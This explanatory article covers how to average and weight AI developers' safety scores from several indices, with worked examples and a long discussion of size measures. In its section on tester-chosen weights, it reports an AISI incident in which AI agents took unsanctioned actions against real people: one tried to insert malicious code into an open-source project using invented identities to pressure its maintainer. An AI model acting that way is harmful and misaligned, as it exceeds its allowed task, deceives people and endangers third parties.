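# How to combine and report AI safety metrics from several developers

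## The safety metrics that exist for AI developers, and what averaging them involves

Several organisations now publish scores for how advanced AI developers handle safety. Some ask experts to grade each company. Others use a checklist of what each company has disclosed, or mark its written safety policy against a standard. The result is a *developer-level metric*, a number describing one developer's safety practice or results at one date. Many readers want to know about the industry as a whole, so publishers and journalists often condense these metrics into a *combined figure*, one number computed from the developer-level metrics of several developers. For example, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, has a combined figure in its title, the average score on one such scorecard, which fell from 58 to 40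 out of 100 in a year.

A combined figure depends on both the developers' scores and the weight given to each developer. For example, two hypothetical developers, Alpha and Beta, are each scored out of 100 on two dates. Alpha has 20% of the users and Beta has 80% on both dates.

| | Share of users | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 20% | 60 | 70 |
| Beta | 80% | 40 | 34 |
| Average, each developer counting half | | 50 | 52 |
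| Average, each counting by its users | | 44 | 41.2 |

If both developers count equally, the industry's average safety score rose by 2 points, but if they are weighted by number of users, it fell by 2.8. Both calculations are correct and use accurately reported scores. Someone who publishes only "the industry average" has chosen one of these weightings, perhaps without noticing.

### The main instruments

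The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest coverage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10).

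Seven outside experts then gave the companies a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators inside a domain, so each expert decided which mattered most. A company's domain score is the mean of the experts' grades for that domain, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't work out how much weight the experts gave to, for example, bug bounties relative to external testing.

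The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, is narrower. It measures how much a company discloses about its main foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots), not how safe the model is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. A company's score is the number of indicators on which it discloses enough.

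Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then reply, and the average score rose by 9.71 points after those exchanges. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the exercise scored considerably higher than the other six, whose reports the team compiled from public information. Wan and colleagues accept that the effort a company puts in accounts for a good part of its score.

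The third instrument covers only documents. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0 (no mention), 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% (exemplary treatment). Phrases like "we may consider" get lower marks than firm commitments.

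This method scores only what a framework says, so a company scores low if its good practices are unwritten and high if it writes promises it doesn't keep. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third of the twelve.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did a simpler review of the same twelve companies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which policies contain which elements. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need new safeguards. Seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and all twelve describe safeguards on deployment.

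### Four kinds of metric

These instruments produce, or could take in, four kinds of numbers. The kinds differ in whether they have a denominator, a count of opportunities by which to divide the events or points.

| Kind | Example | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grade | Domain grades from the Future of Life Institute; framework percentages from Stelling and colleagues | None |
| Checklist total | Points out of 100 from Wan and colleagues | The number of items, identical for every developer |
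| Share or rate | Safety staff as a share of all staff; harmful answers per million conversations | All staff; all conversations. Differs between developers |
| Test result per model | A model's score on a safety benchmark | The number of test questions, which the tester chooses |

The denominator matters because one way to combine developers' metrics is the *pooled rate*, which is total events divided by total opportunities across all developers. This makes sense for harmful answers and conversations, where the pooled rate is the chance that a conversation picked at random from the whole industry contained a harmful answer.

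Checklist scores can be pooled, but the result is the same as the average. The 13 companies in the transparency index together earned 529 of a possible 1,300 points, or 40.69%. Their average score is also 40.69, because every company was scored on the same 100 items.

Expert grades can't be pooled, because a grade such as C+ isn't calculated from a count of events. Anthropic's 34% in the framework study is a weighted mean of judgements about a text, although the percent sign may make it look like the rate of an event.

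Test results are awkward to average. The Current Harms domain of the Future of Life Institute's index draws on several safety benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety and TrustLLM. A benchmark's designers choose its denominator, which is unrelated to how often people use the model. Pooling test questions across developers would give the most weight to the model tested on the most questions. A test result also describes a model rather than a company, so someone must choose a model to represent each developer before averaging. The institute's index and the transparency index both use the flagship model.

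Shares and rates are therefore the metrics best suited to pooling, but they are hard to find. Companies in the transparency index earned on average only 25% of the available points for usage data, and Wan and colleagues note that most companies release no information about the total amount of use. Without that total, a rate per conversation has no denominator, and only raw counts remain. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and failures, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55%, but use of AI also grew, so the two counts alone can't show whether an average use became more or less likely to go wrong.

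### Two layers of weighting

A combined figure depends on two choices of weights. The first is how much each criterion counts in a developer's score, and the second is how much each developer counts in the combined figure.

The three main instruments handle the inner layer quite differently. In the AI Safety Index, each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has, so the four indicators of Existential Safety together count as much as the ten of Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of those four would have a weight of 1/24 in the overall score and each of those ten a weight of 1/60. Reviewers use their own discretion, so the actual weights are unknown and probably differ between reviewers.

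In the transparency index, every indicator counts for 1/100, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the designers wrote about it. There are 12 on how a company acquires its data and 3 on its accountability mechanisms. Weighting the three large domains equally in 2025, instead of at 34%, 30% and 36%, would have left the average at about 41. The score of an individual company with very uneven disclosure could change more.

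Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by their own view of its importance, and they publish the weights so that readers can check the sums. The four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process) count for a quarter each. Anthropic's dimension scores are 26, 21, 41 and 49%, and its overall score is their mean, 34%.

Scores also depend on what a scorer examines, even before any weighting. In the framework study, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the AI Safety Index places Google DeepMind clearly higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to scope, because they credit only explicit commitments in the framework, while other assessments also consider things like safety research and model documentation. The two rankings measure different things, so neither is a mistake, and no choice about the outer layer will reconcile them.

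### The formula

A reader who accepts every one of these scores still has to decide what to do with nine, twelve or thirteen of them. Nearly all the usual answers have the same form:

A = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here xᵢ is developer i's score, and wᵢ is the developer's *weight*, the share of the combined figure A that the score determines. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum runs over the *panel*, the set of developers scored at a given date.

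In an *unweighted average* of n developers, every weight is 1/n. Wan and colleagues calculate their mean this way, so each of the 13 companies has a weight of 1/13, or about 7.7%, and IBM's score of 95 counts as much as xAI's 14. METR's tally has the same structure. If x is 1 for a policy that sets capability thresholds and 0 for one that doesn't, the average over twelve policies is 9/12, or 0.75.

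In a *size-weighted average*, each developer's weight is its share of some stated quantity, such as users, revenue or staff. If developer i has size sᵢ, its weight is wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ. A pooled rate is the special case in which size is the number of opportunities.

When weights stay fixed between two dates, the change in A is the weighted sum of the changes in the scores. Alpha gained 10 points and Beta lost 6, so the change is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 with equal weights and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 6 = −2.8 when weighted by users. The average rises only if Alpha's weight is above 0.375. For example, if Alpha had 40% of the revenue, an average weighted by revenue would rise by 0.4 points, even though the one weighted by users fell.

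Leaving a developer out of the panel amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The three main instruments chose their panels differently, and only five developers appear in all three: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Future of Life Institute selected for capability, continued investment and regional spread. The transparency team approached 23 companies and scored 13; Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined.

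The framework study includes only companies that had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral, had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but not published it, so the averages leave them out. A criterion that a framework doesn't mention scores 0% on the study's scale, so a missing framework would presumably score 0% overall. Adding six zeros would lower the unweighted average of the overall scores from about 19% to about 13%. The better figure depends on whether the subject is the quality of existing frameworks or the state of the companies that promised them.

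Stelling and colleagues report a median, 18%, rather than a mean. A median doesn't fit the formula with weights chosen in advance, because it depends on which developers are in the middle, but here it is close to the mean. They also calculate a "peer ceiling" of 54% by taking the best mark that any company achieved on each criterion. This also combines results from twelve companies into a single number, but no company scored that high, and it isn't an average of their overall scores.

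### Letter grades as numbers

Averaging letter grades also requires an assumption about the distance between them. The grades are ordinal, so they show that a B is better than a C but not by how much. To calculate averages, the Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers using the grade point scale of American universities, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. On that scale, moving from an F to a D adds one point, the same as moving from a C to a B.

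The numbers assigned to letter grades can decide whether an average changes. Suppose one developer rises from F to D while another falls from B to C. If the grades from F up to B are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.5 both before and after. A reader who thinks that getting out of the failing grade matters more than the difference between a B and a C might number them 0, 2, 3 and 4 instead, and the average would then rise from 2 to 2.5. Both numberings keep the letters in the same order, and nothing in the grades themselves favours one over the other.

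Taking the median across an odd number of developers solves only part of the problem. The same developer stays in the middle if the grades are renumbered in the same order, but the institute has already averaged each company's grades across reviewers and then across domains to produce its overall score in the AI Safety Index.

Converting the averages back into letters loses information as well. OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+, and its grade appears as a C in the report's scorecard but a C+ in the text. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55 when converted back into numbers, but its published overall score is 2.66. It is better to compute a combined figure from the index's numerical scores than from its letters.

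## What an unweighted average measures and what a size-weighted average measures

The nine numerical scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index have an unweighted average of 1.27, close to a D+. This is the expected score of a company picked at random, with each of the nine equally likely. The user-weighted average is the expected score of the company whose product a randomly picked user uses. Weighting by staff or conversations gives the expected score when the random pick is an employee or a conversation.

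The unweighted average, 1.27, is a loose description of the typical developer. Only Meta, at 1.32, scores close to it. Five of the nine companies score 0.88 or less, and three much higher scores pull the average up. The median company, Z.ai, scores 0.88.

Weighting by size could change the combined figure a lot. The three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. If the leaders together have weight W, and the weights are equal within each group, the combined figure is about 0.75 + 1.56W. In the unweighted average, W is 1/3 and the grade is a D+. If the leaders hypothetically had 80% of the users, weighting by users would raise the figure to 2.0, a C, even if no company did anything differently.

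The economics paper *What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2015) advises researchers who want to describe a population to weight their data if the sample would not otherwise represent it. The first step is therefore to name the population. If it is the nine companies, the panel already contains all of them and needs no weights. If it is all use of the nine companies' products, one score per company represents it poorly because some companies account for far more use than others, and weighting by use corrects for that.

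Solon and colleagues discuss causal research separately. Suppose a new law improved the practices of large developers but not small ones. The average effect per developer would be smaller than the average effect per user, and a researcher would have to decide which to estimate. Whether weighting helps estimate the chosen average depends on the study's design.

### How far apart the two averages are

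A short derivation shows when the choice matters. Let x̄ be the unweighted average of n scores and A the size-weighted one. Because the weights sum to 1,

A − x̄ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)

The differences xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so subtracting 1/n times their sum changes nothing:

A − x̄ = Σ (wᵢ − 1/n)(xᵢ − x̄)

Each developer contributes one product to this sum. The product is positive if the developer's size and score are both above average or both below average, and negative if one is above and the other below. When larger developers tend to score better, the positive products outweigh the negative ones, and the size-weighted average is higher than the unweighted average.

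In a hypothetical group of three developers, the unweighted average share of staff who work on safety is 6%.

| | Staff | Safety staff | Safety share | Weight | Weight minus 1/3 | Share minus 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 0.80 | +0.467 | −4 | −1.87 |
| Delta | 1,500 | 75 | 5% | 0.15 | −0.183 | −1 | +0.18 |
| Epsilon | 500 | 55 | 11% | 0.05 | −0.283 | +5 | −1.42 |

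The products sum to −3.1, so the staff-weighted average is 6 − 3.1 = 2.9%. Gamma accounts for most of the gap because it is very large and has the lowest share. Delta's share is close to the average, so its size hardly matters.

In statistical terms the gap is n times the covariance of weights and scores, covariance being the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. The same gap can also take a form that needs only summary numbers:

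A − x̄ = r × (spread of sizes ÷ average size) × spread of scores

Here r is the correlation between size and score, and "spread" means the standard deviation, calculated by dividing by n. For the three developers, r is −0.83, the relative spread of sizes is 1.00 and the spread of scores is 3.74 points, so their product is again −3.1 points. If any of the three factors is zero, the two averages are equal, so large differences in size don't guarantee a large gap between the averages.

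This form is useful when someone publishes an unweighted average without the developers' sizes. A correlation is always between -1 and 1, so the gap can't be larger than the product of the other two factors. The nine scores in the AI Safety Index have a spread of 0.80 grade points. If the companies' sizes varied about as much, relative to their average, as those of the three hypothetical developers, weighting by size could move the index's average up or down by at most 0.80 points, which is most of the distance from a D+ to a C+.

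### Pooled rates are already weighted

In the table above, the three developers together have 290 safety staff among 10,000 employees, which is 2.9%, exactly the staff-weighted average. This always happens. If developer i has eᵢ events among mᵢ opportunities, then

Σeᵢ / Σmᵢ = Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) × (eᵢ / mᵢ)

The last factor is the developer's own rate, and the factor before it is the developer's share of all opportunities. Publishers rarely mention that these shares act as weights, probably because dividing one total by another doesn't feel like choosing weights.

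For example, Olson (2026) reported a March 2026 estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees. The estimate appeared in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The column doesn't give a percentage, but 373 out of 11,000 is 3.4%, and readers will naturally take that as the share of staff that a typical lab puts on safety.

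The size-weighted average of 3.4% is the chance that a randomly chosen employee of the four labs works on safety. According to the text in Mint, Google DeepMind has a workforce of about 4,000, which would give it about 36% of the weight in that figure, compared with 25% in an unweighted average.

The column doesn't give enough information to calculate the unweighted average. It gives a safety headcount only for Anthropic (119) and doesn't give Anthropic's total staff. Anthropic's share was above 3.4% if it had fewer than about 3,500 employees, and below 3.4% if it had more. The table shows two invented ways to divide the same totals among four labs.

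| | Total staff | Safety staff, first split | Safety staff, second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab | 4,000 | 100 | 125 |
| Equally large lab | 4,000 | 100 | 125 |
| Medium lab | 2,500 | 119 | 119 |
| Small lab | 500 | 54 | 4 |
| All four | 11,000 | 373 | 373 |
| Pooled rate | | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Average of the four shares | | 5.1% | 3.0% |

The pooled rate is the same in both cases, even though the small lab has more than a tenth of its people working on safety in one and almost none in the other.

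The counts are also unreliable. When the labs declined to give Olson numbers, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm counted generously, including bug bounty participants and safety fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that its safety work is spread across its teams. If that is right, a count of dedicated safety staff understates its effort, and no choice of weights can correct the undercount.

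Companies don't publish official figures for how many people work on safety research. In its survey for the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many technical staff were on its safety research teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or described their work without saying how many people were on them.

A poorly chosen denominator distorts both a developer's own rate and its weight in a pooled rate. The post *How much of AI labs' research is safety* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, compares the share of each lab's research that concerns safety. A commenter points out that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of other science, while none of the labs publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Those science papers lower Google DeepMind's safety share. If someone pooled the labs' papers,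 the same papers would also increase Google DeepMind's weight, so the lab with the most distorted share would have the most weight.

### When a tester chooses the weights

A company's headcount is at least a fact about the company, whereas a tester decides how many times to run each model.

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. They found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI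 found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. AISI also reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. It reports that only one of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes all the other unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
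| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

If each of the seven models counts equally, the average rate is 3.4%. If AISI had tested only the two named models, with equal numbers of runs and the same rates, the pooled rate would have been 11.9%. The actual pooled rate is as high as 8.2% because Mythos 5, the model with the highest rate, had 35% of the runs rather than a seventh. Readers can't calculate an unweighted average across developers because AISI doesn't name the other five models or their makers.

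Counting every model equally also has a problem, because it gives full weight to rates estimated from very few runs. The five unnamed models had about nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still get through nine runs without an incident about 39% of the time, so a rate of 0% from nine runs is weak evidence. Solon and colleagues discuss precision as one motive for weighting, and it seems to favour the pooled rate, which gives more weight to models with more runs. But extra precision is only useful if the pooled rate estimates something of interest. The rates of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear to differ widely, so the pooled rate depends on the share of runs AISI gave each model, and nobody uses the models in those proportions.

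The runs weren't independent either, because one run could make another more likely to go wrong. AISI reports that one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that later agents found and used them. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. For this evaluation, the separate rates, each with its number of runs, are more informative than either average.

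### A case where the weights decided the trend

Economists have argued for decades about whether the world's countries are becoming more or less equal, and much of the disagreement is about how to weight each country. Milanovic (2007), in *Globalization and Inequality*, distinguishes two measures based on each country's average income per person. The unweighted measure counts every country once, which he compares to the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one ambassador. In the weighted measure, every person in the world is an ambassador with their country's average income.

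From about 1978 to 2000, unweighted inequality between countries rose while population-weighted inequality fell, even though both were calculated from the same incomes. According to an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, far more poor and middle-income countries stagnated or shrank than grew, so the typical poor country fell further behind. But the countries that grew included China and India, which have almost 40% of the world's population.

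China has a weight of about 20% in Milanovic's weighted measure and below 1% in the unweighted measure, which covers more than 150 countries. When he leaves China out of the weighted measure, inequality no longer falls and may even rise. The direction of the worldwide trend therefore depended on China's weight.

Accounts differ on the exact dates. *Dynamics of Inequality*, by Therborn, describes the unweighted measure as rising steeply only from 1980 to 1995 and then levelling off, and the weighted measure as falling since its series began in 1952. Therborn agrees with Milanovic that the two moved in opposite directions in the 1980s and early 1990s.

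The reasons for preferring one set of weights apply to inequality as well as to averages, although the formula for the gap between two averages doesn't, because inequality is a measure of spread. Milanovic finds the unweighted measure useful for judging whether development policies work, because economic theory predicts that poor countries should catch up and each country is a separate test of that prediction. He values the weighted measure mainly as an approximation to inequality between individual people, for which good data are scarce. Similarly, the unweighted average across AI developers suits questions about how developers behave, and the size-weighted average suits questions about what happens to people.

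### The case for equal weights

Supporters of equal weights can argue that each developer should count once if the question is how common good decisions are among developers, because each one decides what to test, what to publish and when to hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute addresses its recommendations to individual companies. It asks OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Meta to strengthen whistleblower protections. Each company's management can make these changes however many users it has.

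These decisions may not be separate. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when risks become too high, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A leading company's decision may therefore influence the others. Giving the leader extra weight for that influence would count it twice if smaller companies follow the leader, because their own scores would already reflect it.

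An unweighted average depends on what counts as one developer, which can be hard to decide. If two of the nine companies merged, their combined weight would fall from 2/9 to 1/8, even if neither company changed how it works. It is reasonable to count each organisation that controls its own model releases as one developer, but mergers and spin-offs would still change the average.

Equal weights also make sense if the harm a developer can do doesn't depend much on its number of users. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that xAI's model Grok generated sexualised images of children. Such images injure people who may never have used Grok. The article also quotes an unnamed former employee's claim that xAI has "zero safety whatsoever", which is thin evidence about the company's practices. The images show more directly that a developer can do serious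 harm while it is still, according to other former staff, trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is a mathematical version of this argument for rare disasters. Suppose developer i has a small probability pᵢ of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of at least one disaster is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) ≈ Σpᵢ = n × p̄

where Π means multiplying the terms together. With three developers at 0.1%, 0.1% and 3%, the exact probability is 3.19% and the sum is 3.2%. Here p̄ is the unweighted average, and the number of users appears nowhere.

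However, a safety grade doesn't measure the probability of disaster, which also depends on how capable a company's models are. A careless company with weak models may be less dangerous than a careful one with very powerful models. The institute credits Anthropic's Mythos system with finding thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and a small lapse with a model like that could do more damage than a large lapse with a much weaker one. An index can partly address this by including only developers of highly capable models, and the institute did use capability as one of its criteria, but its nine companies can still differ greatly in capability. Ignoring those differences looks like the weakest step in the case for equal weights, at least for catastrophic risk.

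### The case for size weights

Some harms occur during ordinary use and increase with it. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Suppose two chatbots each give one dangerous answer per million conversations. If one has 50 million conversations in a month and the other has 500 million, the first gives 50 dangerous answers and the second gives 500. Multiplying the average rate weighted by conversations by the total number of conversations gives the total number of dangerous answers. The unweighted average gives the same total only if the developers are equally large or size happens to be unrelated to the rate.

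An average weighted by public users can miss harm from systems that the public can't use. The configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests weren't commercially available, so they would have had a weight of zero, yet the agents used them to target real people. AISI concludes that harm may also come from capable agents working inside a research setting, away from any customer.

A defender of size weights can reply that they should apply only to metrics about ordinary use, such as rates of harmful answers or the handling of users' data. That seems largely right, but it makes it hard to justify weighting the overall score in the AI Safety Index by number of users. That score combines user privacy and benchmark performance with whistleblowing policy, tests for dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of models inside the company, and only some of these affect people in proportion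 to how much they use the product.

Weighting by size also assumes that one score describes what all of a developer's users get. A company's customers may use different models with different safeguards, and a teenager and a bank may face different risks from the same model. Milanovic's weighted measure simplifies in the same way by assigning everyone in China the country's average income. According to the Center for American Progress, differences between countries' average incomes explain about two thirds of the inequality between individuals, which gives researchers some idea of how much this simplification leaves out. Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for AI users. Where a developer publishes usage for each model, an analyst can avoid part of the problem by weighting models instead of companies.

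One very large developer can dominate a user-weighted average. Suppose that one of nine companies has 80% of the users and keeps the same score, while the other eight each lose a full grade point. The user-weighted average falls by only 0.2 points, and the unweighted average falls by 0.89. Someone who cares about exposure can accept this, because four fifths of users rely on the company whose score didn't change. But if many of them switched to the other eight companies the following year, they would face lower standards that the user-weighted average had barely reflected.

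## Which measure of size to use, and when not to average

The relative size of Anthropic and OpenAI depends heavily on the measure used. Anthropic has about 62% of the two companies' combined revenue, 41% of their computing power and 13% of their US users. An analyst who weights by size could therefore treat Anthropic as the larger company or as about a seventh the size of OpenAI. Each measure represents a different kind of exposure, and each has gaps in its data.

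### Users

The number of users shows how many people a company's practices reach. It suits metrics about ordinary use, such as the protection of personal data or the rate of harmful answers to people in distress.

Companies choose when to release user figures and which unit to use. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Social Media Today reports about 117 million monthly users for xAI's chatbot Grok. A monthly count includes everyone who used a product at least once that month, so someone who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts.

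The only figure at hand for Google's Gemini is 900 million monthly users. It comes from *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026*, a page on a software vendor's website, which is a weak source. It also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 900 million weekly users, because Gemini's weekly figure could be much lower.

A single outside estimate for several products avoids the mismatch. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the market research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Gemini and 5.4% will use Claude. These percentages cover only one country and three products, and a person who uses two of the products counts twice.

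User counts also treat all users alike. A programmer who runs Claude all day counts the same as someone who asks it one question a week, and paying users count the same as free ones, though only about 50 million of ChatGPT's users pay, roughly one in eighteen. Emarketer's analyst describes Claude as solid among businesses but uncompetitive with consumers, so weighting by users probably understates how much people rely on Claude.

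### Revenue

Revenue reflects how much AI customers buy, and so roughly how much work they hand over to models. It suits metrics about commercial deployment, such as safeguards on products sold to businesses.

Revenue figures used to be scarce. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* points out that the frontier companies were all private, parts of larger groups, or based in countries with weak disclosure rules. Anthropic has since filed accounts so it can sell shares to the public. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of that year at $2.545 billion. That leaves about $2.05 billion for the last quarter, or $8.2 billion a year at that pace.

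OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion comes from documents a journalist obtained, and later figures come from press reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the most recent figure.

Most such reports give a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. When companies are growing this fast, the run rate depends heavily on its date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, which makes the annual rate $19 billion or $46 billion depending on the quarter. An analyst should take all companies' figures from the same date, even if the safety scores have a different date.

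The two companies also record revenue differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when customers buy through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, OpenAI records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* adds that OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030.

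### The conglomerate problem

Google, Meta and Alibaba publish revenue for the whole group, most of which has little to do with selling access to AI models. If a revenue-weighted average used a hypothetical $400 billion of group revenue for Google, $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, Google would have 79% of the weight, mostly because of search advertising.

A company's AI revenue is hard to estimate separately. For 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, inferred Google's revenue from models by comparing Gemini's web traffic and app data with those of ChatGPT and Claude, so a revenue weight based on that estimate is partly a user weight. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of revenue, staff and users, doesn't yet cover Alibaba because there is too little data.

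Even the revenue of a separate AI division can be a misleading measure of size. xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, and according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*, the division's revenue rose from $737 million to $2.56 billion in a year. SpaceX attributes the increase mainly to renting out data centres, with Anthropic and Google among the customers. If safety scores were weighted by revenue, xAI's score would count for more because its competitors rent its servers, even though these rentals don't bring anyone into contact with Grok. The division also includes the social network X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that, without X's older advertising business, AI brought in only 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue.

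Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Some of these firms earn money from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, so their AI revenue figures depend on a judgment about how much of that income to credit to the models.

### Staff

Staff numbers measure how many people work under a company's internal rules, so they suit metrics such as the share of employees in safety teams or the quality of whistleblower protection.

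Epoch AI collects headcounts from company statements and news reports, and warns that they aren't fully comparable. For Google, it counts only Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside Google DeepMind, so weighting by headcount gives Google DeepMind too little weight. Headcounts also depend on how much work each company outsources.

Staff weights change more slowly than revenue weights. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier, while its revenue over the preceding twelve months had grown by about 1,200%. If all other companies had stayed the same size, Anthropic's weight relative to each of them would have multiplied by 2.7 using headcount and by 13 using revenue.

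### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, is a proxy for what a company can do with its models, including research and internal use that the public doesn't see. It is therefore a better measure of size than the number of users for metrics about dangerous-capability tests, security or the monitoring of models inside the company.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. Epoch AI based these estimates on power figures, financial filings and data centre analysis. Only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

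These figures describe the chips each company uses, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so weighting by ownership would almost remove two of the three best-scoring companies from the average.

Total compute combines training and research with inference, the computing that answers users' requests. An analyst concerned with customers' exposure would want only the inference figure, while one concerned with dangerous new abilities would want the figure for research and training. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and the other uses, but the five-company estimates give only totals. The estimates also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

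### Models and outputs

The number of models is the easiest measure to obtain but probably the worst to weight by, because a developer that releases one model in ten sizes would get ten times the weight of a developer that releases a single size.

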